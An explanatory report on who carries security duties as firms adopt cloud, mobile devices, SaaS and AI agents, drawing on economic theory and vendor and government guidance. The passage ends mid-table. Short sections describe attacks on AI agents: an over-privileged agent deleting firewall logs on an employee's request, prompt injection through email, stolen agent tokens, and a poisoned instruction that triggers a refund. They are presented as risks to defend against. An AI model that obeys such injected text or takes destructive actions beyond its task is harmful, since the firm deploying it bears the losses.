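# Who takes on security when firms adopt new computing: cloud, mobile devices, SaaS and AI agents

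## What cloud, mobile devices, SaaS and AI agents changed for corporate security

Corporate computer security protects a firm's data, accounts and machines from unauthorized access. Since 2006, firms have moved much of their computing onto rented servers, smartphones that often belong to employees, and software that a vendor runs for them. They are now adding AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. Each of these changes split security work that one department used to do. Vendors took over part of it and the firm kept the rest, often without deciding which of its teams would do it.

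In 2005, a wholesaler with 400 employees might have kept its mail and accounting servers in a locked room and bought the desktop computers its staff used. Its IT department would have looked after everything, from the lock on the door to passwords and software updates. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training unit for cloud customers, describes such a firm as "100 percent responsible" for its security. Few large firms were organized this neatly, but there was little doubt about who should fix a weak password on the mail server.

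### What each transition took out of the department's hands

Cloud computing meant that a firm's IT department might no longer know about every server the firm used. In *Amazon EC2 Beta*, Jeff Barr of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, described how firms had previously bought or rented enough servers for their present needs, then guessed at future traffic and paid for that capacity in advance. This helped security because the IT department normally handled the order and so knew the server existed. EC2, the service Barr was announcing, let a customer start a virtual server (a share of a physical machine that behaves like a whole one) for 10 cents an hour. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards agency's reference text, lists self-service as an essential feature of the cloud, meaning that customers can order capacity without dealing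 with anyone at the provider. A developer with a company credit card can also do so without dealing with anyone in IT.

Mell and Grance distinguish three kinds of rented computing. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented machinery, as when the wholesaler runs its web shop on a virtual server. With platform as a service (PaaS) the provider also runs the operating system, and the wholesaler uploads only the code of the shop. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program that people use over the internet, such as webmail. Their definitions and Microsoft's summary together give this division of who runs and secures what:

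| Layer | Own servers | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Firm | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Firm | Firm | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Firm | Firm | Firm | Provider, with some settings left to the firm |
| Data, user accounts, staff devices | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |

A shared responsibility model sets out in writing which security duties belong to a service's provider and which belong to its customer. In the best-known example, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after the data center and the host machines, while a customer who rents a virtual server installs the server's updates and sets its firewall.

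With smartphones, companies lost control of the devices used for work. Research In Motion's BlackBerry had long offered central management, but Ryan Faas recalled in Computerworld in 2010 that the first iPhone gave employers no way to require a passcode, encrypt business data or remotely erase a lost phone. Workers brought in their own devices anyway, and Faas wrote that IT departments might not know which ones. This is unsanctioned adoption, in which staff or business units use a technology before IT or security has approved it. Another example is a sales team that opens a free file-sharing account for its price lists.

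Mobile device management (MDM) software gave employers back some control. It lets them set rules on phones and tablets and lock or wipe them, for example when one is lost. To enroll an iPhone in 2010, an employee visited a company web page, logged in and agreed to the company's settings. The employer's server could then check more than 20 facts about the phone, including whether it had a passcode. Apple built the part that ran on the phone and largely left the management servers to other companies. Faas noted that those companies could not have built the whole system themselves because it needed a process that ran constantly in the background. Employers could therefore control only what Apple's interface allowed.

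With SaaS, the vendor runs the application. If the wholesaler replaces its mail server with a webmail subscription, the vendor installs and repairs the mail software, while the wholesaler still manages its data, its accounts and a page of settings. Mell and Grance mention those settings only briefly, as a "possible exception" to the provider's control, but one of them may determine whether staff can share a document with anybody on the internet. SaaS products also connect to one another through access tokens, which are digital credentials that let one program act in another without a password. An employee who allows a scheduling app to read a work calendar has created one, and a thief who copies a valid token may be able to read the calendar too.

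When a firm uses AI agents, it gives up choosing the individual steps its software takes. In a mail program or a phone app, a user or a programmer decides what happens next. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with its own permissions or borrowed ones. For example, an agent might read a supplier's invoice, check it against the order and pay it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says that no definition of an agent is generally accepted. It separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides, which depends on its instructions and on how closely humans are involved. A firm can limit both in advance.

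*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates the consequence with an invented case. A firm gives an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies call for strict least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. For example, they say a calendar bot that works for one person should not see everybody's meetings.

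Outsiders can attack a firm through prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, an attacker's email could contain text that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Agents also hold access tokens, which the agencies warn attackers can steal if a firm never replaces them, protects them badly or shares them among several agents. The thief can then act under the agent's name.

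### Timeline

The first cloud services and the iPhone have launch dates. SaaS and agents spread gradually, and surveys are the best guide to their timing.

- March 14, 2006: Amazon opened S3, which stores files over the internet, at 15 cents per gigabyte a month. According to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), customers could make stored objects private or public from the start.
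- August 24, 2006: EC2 followed as a limited test. AWS (2006) promised customers new servers within minutes.
- 2007: Apple (2007) announced the iPhone on January 9. Sales began on June 29, a date that Apple (2007) confirmed in a notice the day before.
- 2010: On April 8, Apple (2010) previewed a service through which employers' servers could configure, query, lock or wipe managed iPhones. It reached users in June, three years after the first sales.
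- 2014 to 2025: The share of EU enterprises that paid for cloud services rose from 17.8% to 52.7%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 85% among large businesses. Of all the businesses that bought cloud services, 85% used them for email and 72% for office software, both typical SaaS products.
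- 2025: For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), researchers at UC Berkeley, IBM Research and elsewhere surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and carried out 20 case studies. Agents were already at work in many industries, mostly on a short leash: 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened.
- 2026: Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

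### Vulnerability, misconfiguration and the unsafe default

Suppose a thief reads the files on a stolen phone. If a bug lets anyone past the lock screen, the phone has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in the product itself. If the owner never set a passcode, the cause is a misconfiguration, meaning the product works as designed but its owner didn't choose a safe setting that was available. The maker has to fix the vulnerability and can do so for every customer with one update, whereas each owner has to set a passcode.

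Software makers and customers can share responsibility for updates. Under AWS's model, a customer who rents a virtual server must patch its operating system. A flaw in that system is still a vulnerability for its maker to fix, but a customer who doesn't install the patch has neglected its own duty.

The hard cases involve defaults, the settings a product has until somebody changes them. Suppose a maker ships an office router with the password "admin" and instructions in the manual to change it. The buyer does not change it, and an intruder logs in. This fits the definition of misconfiguration, because the router worked as designed and the buyer could have chosen a better password, but the maker knew that some buyers would never open the manual.

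Specialists who catalogue security flaws tend to count such a default against the product. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, an entry from a public catalogue of software weaknesses reproduced by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, covers settings that are unsafe as shipped but that the maker intends the installer or administrator to change. The CVE Program gives publicly known vulnerabilities their standard reference numbers. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organizations that assign the numbers should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, including those that surprise users or give an attacker immediate access. They may decline to do so if the default is consistently documented and widely known, and they should decline if an authorized user moved away from the default and the effect of the change is well documented or commonly understood.

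The CVE Program admits that these decisions require judgment and lead to disputes. Suppliers have a strong influence on them because many of the numbering organizations are suppliers that assign numbers to flaws in their own products. The organization whose remit fits best, often the supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign a number. If a supplier accepts that its default was a vulnerability, the other organizations should agree.

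Either the maker or the customer could therefore be responsible for the router's default password, depending on how well the manual and common knowledge covered it. It seems most accurate to say that the maker is responsible for shipping an unsafe default and the customer for leaving a documented one in place, so both can be at fault in a single break-in.

### The external and the internal division of duties

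Being "responsible" can mean doing the work, being accountable for the outcome whoever did the work, or being liable, which means having to pay under law or contract when something goes wrong. In a firm's computing, an administrator may install the updates, the head of IT may answer for them to the board, and the company may pay any fine. Shared responsibility models deal mainly with the work. AWS's version lists tasks such as patching and configuration, and a customer who wants to know who pays for a failure has to check the contract and the law.

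Every transition raises the questions of how to divide security duties between vendor and customer (the external division) and how to assign the customer's share to particular teams and people (the internal division).

A provider can state in writing which security tasks belong to the customer but leave open who within the customer's organization does them. Microsoft's summary lists data, devices and accounts as the customer's responsibility in every case, but the customer may be a company with 5,000 employees. If a developer in the marketing department puts client addresses into rented storage, the customer is responsible for whether that storage is private or public. The developer may assume that the security team checks such settings, but the security team may not know that the storage exists.

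Agents again raise the questions of how to divide security duties within a firm and between the firm and its vendors. IMDA asks organizations to define both, and its 2026 revision separates the companies that provide agent platforms from those that build systems or applications on them, so the external duties are now divided among more than two parties. Internally, the central role is the agent owner, the person or body that answers for everything an agent does. For the invoice assistant, this might be the finance director, who would then answer even for a payment that no human approved. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, describes advice to tie agents to a human user or department that authorizes their actions. Accountability is weaker with a department than with a person, since each member can assume that a colleague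 is watching. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want firms to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but let each firm choose the owner.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Economic theory can identify who could prevent a loss most cheaply, though firms may assign the duty to someone else. Contracts and official guidance record which duties a vendor accepted on paper and which it left to the customer. Company histories can show which team ended up doing the work, at least in firms willing to discuss it. Breach reports trace a loss to a neglected duty, but they can't show how many firms neglected the same duty without suffering a breach. Automated internet scans can count exposed systems even if they were never breached, but seldom show who should have secured them. Surveys record who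 managers believe is in charge, which may differ from who does the work. Forecasts use the experience with cloud, phones and SaaS to make testable predictions about agents.

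## Economic theory: who should carry a security duty

Lawyers and economists debated who should pay for accidents long before cloud computing. Guido Calabresi gave the best-known answer in his 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important work in fifty years on tort, the law of compensation for harm. Calabresi argued that the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply, should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than preventing it.

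Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, added a rule for cases where nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is. The cost should go to whoever can most easily pay or persuade that avoider to act. They also held that efficiency is only one ground for a legal rule, since a society may also care about who ends up richer.

### An unsafe default in numbers

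Suppose a provider rents file storage to 10,000 firms, and anyone on the internet can read a customer's files until the customer changes a setting. All the customers want their files private. Changing the default for everyone would cost the provider $500,000. A customer can make its own files private for $300, roughly half a day of an administrator's time. Open storage has a 1% chance of a leak that does $100,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $1,000 per customer.

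| Who bears the loss | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Changes the default once | $0.5 million |
| Customers | Each closes its own storage | $3 million |
| Neither (outsiders, such as patients whose records leak) | Nothing | $10 million |

The figure for customers is optimistic because it assumes they all know about the setting. If a fifth never notice it, 8,000 firms spend $300 each and 2,000 face an expected loss of $1,000 each, for a total of $4.4 million.

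Customers who bear the loss could in principle pay the provider to change the default, which would cost $50 per customer and save each of them $300. Calabresi and Melamed accept that such bargains would produce an efficient result no matter who the law first made bear the loss, but only if bargaining cost nothing and everyone had perfect knowledge. Here, the new default would also protect customers who did not contribute, so each would rather let the others pay. The provider already has a contract with every customer and can write to them all, so under the rule for doubtful cases the loss should probably fall on the provider even if nobody could tell whose fix was cheaper.

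### Why the loss often falls on somebody else

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that bad incentives cause poor security at least as much as bad technology does. Security is likely to fail when the party that could protect a system doesn't suffer from its failure. Anderson's main example was cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud hit them. US banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, so bigger security budgets can't explain the difference, though the countries' banks surely differed in other ways.

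Anderson also explained why a sensible vendor might ship an insecure product. In markets where early customers attract later ones, a vendor benefits from arriving first and fixing security by the third version. Vendors also need outside developers to build on their products, and mandatory security makes that harder. In the storage example, a developer trying out the service gets a working demonstration sooner if the files are open. The vendor therefore leaves security to users, including many who are neither able nor willing to handle it.

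The customer's own managers may not correct this. Anderson observed that they often knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers, because that choice is unlikely to get them fired.

### When several parties must make an effort

Security often depends on what several parties do. Hal Varian modeled this in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) with two parties who choose efforts x₁ and x₂. The chance that the system works is P(F), where F combines the two efforts. A party that gains v from a working system and has a cost of c per unit of effort expects a payoff of P(F)·v − c·x. How much effort each party chooses depends on the form of F and on both parties' ratios of benefit to cost, v/c.

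| Case | Formula | Who determines security if each acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | F = x₁ + x₂ | The party with the highest v/c, while the other does nothing |
| Weakest link | F = min(x₁, x₂) | The party with the lowest v/c |
| Best shot | F = max(x₁, x₂) | The party with the highest v/c, while the other does nothing |

The storage default is close to a best-shot problem, since the files are safe if either the provider or the customer closes public access to them. Varian showed that the party with the higher cost may then do all the work. Suppose a unit of effort costs the provider $1 and the customer $3, and a working system is worth $2 to the provider and $12 to the customer. The provider's ratio of benefit to cost is 2 and the customer's is 4, so the customer does everything, at three times the provider's cost. The result is the same if the provider moves first, as a vendor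 does when it chooses a default, because the party with the lower ratio can do nothing and rely on the other to step in.

The layers of a rented server are more like a weakest-link system. A provider may guard its building perfectly, but an intruder can still enter through an operating system that the customer never updated. The same is true when 50 developers can each make a company's files public. Varian found that adding people whose costs differ makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the least motivated person determines the result and nobody gains by being more careful than that person.

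In the total-effort case, Varian would place liability on the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, and fine it an amount equal to the other party's loss. This is Calabresi's rule, which Varian warned is correct only in rather special circumstances. It fails in the weakest-link case because a customer who expects full compensation has no reason to install updates. A court would instead have to set a standard of care for both parties and hold liable whichever fell short. A written division of duties can serve a similar purpose if it specifies how much each party must do.

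### The business unit that is paid for speed

The same problem arises inside the customer's organization. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, some of them hard to measure. For example, factory workers who must both produce goods and look after the machines may neglect the machines if they are paid by the piece, because pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the case for rewarding the easily measured one. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer measures output well.

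If a sales department earns a bonus for putting an AI agent to work by the end of the quarter, it has good reason to skip a careful check of the agent's access, which might take two weeks. Everyone can see the launch date, but hardly anyone can see whether the agent has more access than it needs. The department has even more reason to skip the check if the whole company's budget would pay for a breach. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about individual employees, so applying their argument to a department is an extension, but a manager with a launch target faces much the same choice.

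Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests several remedies. The firm could shrink the bonus or forbid any launch without approval, since a constraint can replace a reward when performance is hard to measure. It could also separate the jobs. They found that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that easily measured tasks should go to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another. This favors a security team with no launch targets. Separation is harder with AI agents, though, because whoever designs the work also decides much of what the agent needs to access.

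### Limits of the least-cost rule

The provider in the storage example knew what its customers wanted, but real providers often don't. Some customers, such as a firm that publishes a website, need some files to be public. Suppose 10% of customers want open storage and reopening it costs them $300 each. A closed default then costs $800,000 in all, against $2.7 million for an open default that the other 90% must close. The closed default remains cheaper until about 42% of customers want public files. So, at least with these numbers, not knowing what customers want is a weaker excuse for an open default than it first appears. The provider may still hesitate, because the customers it annoys could include the developers it most wants to attract.

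Another objection is that vendors may improve security without any liability. A provider that closes its storage saves customers $3 million, and the change pays for itself if the provider can recover more than a sixth of that through higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this for one AI provider that serves several competing firms. Only the firms suffer when the AI causes an accident, but they will pay more for a safer one, so the provider invests in safety. It may still invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. An extension of the model that makes the provider liable gives similar results. The accidents in the paper are everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and the formula for their cost matches one that economists already used for security breaches.

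This kind of discipline requires buyers who can recognize a safer product. Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market to show what happens when they can't. If buyers cannot tell $3,000 cars from $1,000 ones, they offer about $2,000, the owners of good cars withdraw, and the price falls to $1,000. Buyers can inspect a default setting more easily than a hidden flaw, so reputation should work better on defaults than on bugs, though it will do little for customers who never look at the settings.

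The parties may also be unsure which of them is the least-cost avoider. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, analyzed accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows the other's costs. Each party's care also lowers the other's expected liability, so both take too little care. Fines for breaking a safety rule work better in this case because they apply whether or not an accident follows. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa had in mind strangers with no time to talk, such as two drivers about to collide. A vendor and its customer can agree in advance on who will handle each security setting, but their agreement will cover only the settings that one of them thought to mention.

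The economist Mario Rizzo went further, doubting that courts can identify the cheaper avoider at all while technology keeps changing, according to a summary of the argument in *The Economics of Strict Liability*. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays regardless of fault, would at least be predictable. The doubt seems strongest for new products, whose makers and users are still learning what can go wrong.

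### Agent providers, platforms and account holders

When a firm's AI purchasing agent orders from an online shop, the firm holds the account, another company may supply the agent, and the shop runs the platform. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose holding responsible whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a given risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the permitted scope and for missing logs, and the platform for negligent login security. The account holder would be responsible for deliberate misuse and for knowingly overriding warnings, and an independent certifier for grossly negligent reviews. Zhang and Xu say that their model does not yield a unique liability rule, so this list is their judgment. The list leaves open who should pay when a firm carelessly gives an agent too much access.

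The model does show why the decision to let agents into accounts can't be left to account holders alone. If users have an unconditional right to send agents into their accounts, the agent's provider spends too little on safety, because it captures only part of the benefit of making the agent safer, and some of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers.

Courts may put the loss on the firm that deployed the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a complaints agent that follows a poisoned instruction and refunds someone who is owed nothing. A court would probably treat the agent as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to the agent's acts. The deployer can easily cap refunds, but the AI model's maker is better placed to train the model to resist such instructions, and could do so once for all its customers. Both precautions are worth having,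 which is a reason to give each party a duty.

Economists disagree about what happens if only the deployer has a security duty and that duty is weak. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist deployer that adapts its product. If the regulator sets a low safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can cut its own effort because the specialist must make up the difference. The finished product may then be less safe than with no rule. Suitable minimums for both firms can leave both better off. Tsoy's model did not produce the backfiring effect, which Tsoy attributes to its simplified costs and the lack of competition among specialists. In both models, the developer's effort affects the final level of safety.

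Another possible principle is that whoever can best spread a loss should pay for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites a California judge's 1944 argument that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public. In the study, three participants assigned 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the AI's deployer, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI system. Software can't pay damages, so someone else must cover the 15%. If the deployer covers all of it, its share rises to 55%. The user or the victim must pay any part that the deployer doesn't.

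### Three claims to test

**Who carries a security duty depends more on the contract than on who is better able to do the work.** Vendors usually write the terms and choose the defaults before a customer signs up, so they can leave customers with work that they could do more cheaply themselves. Contracts that moved a duty to the vendor once the vendor could do it more cheaply would count against this claim.

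**Vendors change unsafe defaults only when those defaults hurt their own business.** The harm may be liability, lost sales, support calls or bad publicity. Because the harm can take so many forms, almost any change could seem to confirm the claim, so it matters whether the harm came before the change. A vendor that changed an unsafe default before customers complained or a breach made the news would be evidence against the claim.

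**Inside firms, the unit that gains from adoption underinvests in security.** If so, business units should launch systems with excessive access and without review more often than teams that have no launch targets. The gap should narrow where a unit pays for its own breaches or needs approval to launch.

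## Contracts and official guidance for cloud, SaaS and mobile devices

Cloud providers began writing down their customers' security duties a few years after the first services opened. AWS published a white paper about its own security on September 11, 2008, as Claburn (2008) reported in *Amazon Pitches The Security Of Its Cloud*. The fourth version added some "shared responsibility principles", according to *Updated*, an undated post on the AWS blog. The post is signed "Steve", probably Steve Riley, who wrote on the blog that he joined in July 2009. Lars Kamp of Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, dates the first full model to a May 2011 post by Barr, who started the AWS blog. That post appears to be *Updated AWS Security White Paper; New Risk and Compliance White Paper*, which mentions the shared responsibility model by name. The principles therefore probably date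 from between July 2009 and May 2011, and the named model from May 2011 at the latest.

### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

AWS says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. Customers must patch the EC2 servers they rent, but AWS runs the operating system and platform for S3, its file storage service. S3 customers still classify their files by sensitivity, choose how to encrypt them and decide who may open them.

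A firm that moves its files from a rented EC2 server to S3 therefore hands over the patching. This is some evidence against the claim that contracts matter more than ability in deciding who takes on a duty, since AWS can patch a storage system once for all its customers, and with S3 it does. But customers who stay on EC2 still do their own patching. Customers manage permissions on both services, which makes sense because AWS can't know which of a wholesaler's employees should see the price list.

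AWS also sorts security measures, which it calls controls, by who carries them out. Customers inherit some entirely from AWS, such as the physical protection of the data center. Customers alone are responsible for others, such as keeping certain data within a particular security zone. For shared controls, AWS and the customer each do a separate job, and either can finish without knowing whether the other has started. For example, AWS gives its own employees security training, and the customer does the same for its employees.

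Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* likewise leaves data, devices and accounts with the customer under every type of service, and adds access management, though Microsoft has a separate model for AI services. Microsoft argues that customers gain by handing over the rest, because firms that run their own data centers often lack the resources to carry out all their security duties. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this argument, but the US standards agency NIST made a similar one in its advice to federal agencies, *Guidelines on Security and Privacy in Public Cloud Computing* (Jansen and Grance, 2011). NIST expected small organizations with few security staff to benefit most.

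### What the customer signs

A shared responsibility model may not be part of the contract. AWS's *Overview of Security Processes* (2016), a later edition of the white paper, contains the model and a notice that the paper is not part of any agreement with customers. Those agreements determine AWS's responsibilities and liabilities.

According to Jansen and Grance, such an agreement usually includes a service level agreement, which sets the expected quality of service and the compensation if the provider falls short. It also includes a privacy policy, a list of forbidden uses, and terms of use that include limits on liability. The provider normally writes all of this and doesn't negotiate. Some providers can change the terms by posting a new version online, without telling the customer directly.

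Some customers negotiate their agreements and might obtain a promise to report breaches, or checks on the provider's employees. They will usually pay more, because uniform terms help keep the cloud cheap, and the result depends on the customer's size and influence. A wholesaler with 400 employees would probably have to take the standard terms. This fits the claim about contracts better than the S3 example does. Small customers can choose among services, but they have little say over how any one service divides security responsibilities.

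Jansen and Grance hold the customer accountable for its choice of cloud and for the security of the outsourced service, whatever the agreement contains. Grance repeated the point when NIST announced the guidelines in January 2012, saying that accountability "cannot be delegated to a cloud provider". The customer therefore has to answer for work that it doesn't do and often can't see. Jansen and Grance advise it to check the provider's assurances independently where possible, including certificates from reviewers whom the provider pays. They concede that a customer may not be able to examine a provider as thoroughly as its own systems. A customer that remains unconvinced and can't add its own safeguards has to reject the service or accept more risk.

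### Google's case for "shared fate"

Google Cloud publishes a division of security duties much like Microsoft's but argues that this split doesn't do enough for customers. Its main complaint is that, to do its share, a customer has to understand every service it uses and the options in each, while providers keep changing their products and launching new ones. Google blames misconfiguration for most cloud breaches.

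Many firms also combine several kinds of service, for example by running an old application on a rented server, using Google's webmail and analyzing sales in a Google database. Each service divides security duties between the firm and the provider in its own way, so the firm has to work out where its security measures overlap and where they leave gaps. Responsibility for handling an incident is especially hard to define because an investigation often needs the provider's help.

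In another post, *It's time for 'shared responsibility' to evolve. Here's why*, Google argues that too rigid a boundary between provider and customer can leave both unsure who handles threat detection, configuration advice and security alerts. This seems plausible, because a provider that sees odd activity in a customer's account may consider it the customer's responsibility, and the customer may assume that the provider would have warned them.

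Google's alternative is "shared fate", under which the provider stays involved after the customer signs up. Google ships safer default settings, supplies ready-made configurations as code, and puts customers in touch with two insurers, Munich Re and Allianz. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Godfrey, a Google Cloud manager, describes a dedicated team that helps customers move to the cloud. Shared fate fits the least-cost rule, since Google can write a safe configuration once for all its customers. Kamp sees merit in Google's view, because the shared responsibility model leaves customers to tighten some services' permissive defaults.

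Shared fate shifts less of the security burden to Google than the name suggests. Google still considers the customer "ultimately accountable" for its own risks, and the customer has to buy the insurance. Some of the help is other Google products, such as Security Command Center Premium. Sharing its customers' fate would mean losing money when they do, but Google's description of the idea contains no such commitment.

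### Australia's advice to buyers

The Australian Signals Directorate published two guides to shared responsibility on October 20, 2025, one for executives and one for individuals and smaller businesses. Its announcement, *Is a misunderstanding of shared responsibility leaving gaps in your cloud security?* (2025), warned of gaps that open when the provider and customer each assume the other is handling a task.

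The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) mainly advises customers to buy services that leave them with less to do. For example, a small business can put its website on a trusted SaaS product so that it doesn't have to manage a web server. The service should be safe with little or no setup, include security features in the basic price, and warn customers of the risks when they change a default. Customers should consider another provider if theirs has no written division of duties. This advice is realistic for firms that can't negotiate, but it only works if a safer product exists.

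The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for executives partly divides security duties within the firm, which the vendors' models don't do. It gives executives questions to raise with particular teams. Lawyers should understand the contract's security requirements and break clauses, procurement staff should put security requirements into contracts, and the security team should review the model for each service. The guidance has no questions for the business unit that wanted the service, though that unit's staff may be adding users and data every day.

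### Why the customer's list for SaaS is misleadingly short

Google makes SaaS customers responsible only for access controls and the data they choose to store. A manager could read this and conclude that the vendor handles almost everything.

"Access controls" covers a lot of work, however. If the wholesaler keeps its customer list in a SaaS sales database, somebody has to create an account for each new employee and close it when the employee leaves. Somebody also has to decide who may export the whole list, who may make other people administrators, and whether a shared link should work for outsiders. These decisions need repeating whenever staff change jobs or the vendor adds a feature.

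Connected applications are even easier to miss. Neither Google's list of two duties nor Microsoft's list of four includes them. When a salesperson connects a scheduling app to the database, the app's maker may be able to read customer records. Connecting the app is a decision about access, so the customer is presumably responsible for it. An administrator who reviews only the list of employees will not find the app's access token, which may keep working after the salesperson has left.

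The entry for data leaves out just as much detail. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide for small businesses suggests 14 questions about a single case, in which the customer deletes a file by accident or a criminal breaks into the account and deletes it. Does the provider back up the data, or must the customer? Can the customer restore an earlier version without help, and has anyone tried? Does the provider report logins from unfamiliar devices, and does it supply adequate logs? Several of the questions are about whether something costs extra, so two customers of the same vendor could have different duties because one bought the cheaper plan.

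### Three ways to own a work phone

NIST published its first guidance on mobile security in 2008, when few employers had to deal with iPhones. It circulated a draft revision, Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guidelines for Managing and Securing Mobile Devices in the Enterprise (Draft)* (2012), and issued the final version in June 2013. According to Route Fifty's *Mobile security guide* (2013), this Revision 1 dropped laptops and basic cell phones and covered both company-issued and privately owned devices. It stood for ten years, until Howell, Franklin and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Managing the Security of Mobile Devices in the Enterprise*, replaced it with Revision 2. They describe three common arrangements:

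| Arrangement | Owner | What the employer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully managed, for work only | Employer | Nearly everything. It can remove text messaging and permit only approved apps |
| Company-owned, with some personal use | Employer | The rules of use and a list of banned apps. Employees may install others |
| Employee-owned | Employee | Work apps and data. It can, for example, block copying out of a work app |

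In a variant of the last arrangement, employees buy their own phones from an approved list, so the firm knows the phones can run its security software. The firm still can't be sure that a phone is free of malware when it connects, or that the employee hasn't removed its built-in restrictions.

The strictest arrangement isn't always the safest. Howell and colleagues warn that staff who find the rules too restrictive or intrusive may use their own devices, send documents to private email accounts or photograph a whiteboard with a personal phone. MDM doesn't fully solve this problem. If an employee then leaves, the firm can't remove company messages from the private account, though it can close the work one.

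### How five parties divide the work on a phone

Cloud providers summarize their division of duties with customers in a chart, but Howell and colleagues offer no such chart for phones. Their summary table lists countermeasures for each threat but not who should carry them out, so a firm has to work that out from the rest of the guide.

Software updates show how the work is divided. When somebody finds a flaw in a phone's operating system, the system's developer has to write the fix, sometimes with other companies whose code is on the same phone. The employee often has to install it, because phones generally don't update themselves unless set to. The MDM vendor supplies the software that reminds the employee and checks which version the phone runs. The employer decides what happens to employees who ignore the reminder, and can cut the phone off from company data or delete the data already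 on it. App developers fix their own apps and must also use the phone's encryption functions correctly, which the employer can't guarantee through any setting.

The employer can therefore impose consequences for a missing update more easily than it can install the update. It also has to protect the MDM system, because an intruder with an administrator's password could weaken the rules on every phone or block every phone from the company's systems. Howell and colleagues recommend strong authentication for administrators and close monitoring of what they do.

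### Remote wipe and consent

Remote wipe depends on a management profile that an administrator installs before the phone receives any work data. If the phone goes missing, the employer's server sends it an erase command. Software on the phone deletes the data, and the administrator can confirm the result on a console. A full wipe removes everything the user has stored and is the usual choice for a company-owned phone. An enterprise wipe removes only the settings, apps and data that the employer put there, which suits an employee's own phone.

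Howell and colleagues call remote wipe "fundamentally unreliable" by itself. A thief can read the files before the command arrives, or switch the phone off to block it. The wipe functions built into iPhones and Android phones need power and a network connection, although some third-party products can wipe a phone that is offline. Employers should therefore encrypt the data and require a good passcode as well.

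Consent is necessary for technical and legal reasons. Phone operating systems let a firm manage a phone only after the user or the firm's IT staff agree. IT staff can agree on a company phone before handing it over, but employees normally have to accept the management profile on their own phones. The employer could also get into legal trouble for deleting data it doesn't own, such as family photographs. Management software may reveal where employees are and which apps they use, so Howell and colleagues want employers to explain what they can see and to get consent for tracking location.

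Employees can refuse security controls on their own phones in a way that cloud providers can't refuse them on their services. The firm is accountable for customer data on a salesperson's phone but needs the salesperson's permission to protect it fully. It can withhold the data from phones without a management profile, or it can manage only the work apps. Managing only the apps doesn't require the employee to enroll the whole phone and may be easier to accept, but it gives the firm less control over the rest of the phone.

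### One customer file in three places

Suppose the wholesaler has a file with the names, addresses and credit limits of 20,000 customers. It keeps one copy on a rented server and another in its SaaS sales database, and a salesperson has saved a third on a personal phone that the firm manages through MDM. The guidance from AWS, Google and NIST leads to roughly this division:

| | Rented server | SaaS application | Employee's phone |
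|---|---|---|---|
| Who patches? | AWS patches the host. The wholesaler patches the operating system and database | The vendor patches the application. The wholesaler keeps its staff's computers up to date | The system maker and app developers write fixes. The employee usually installs them |
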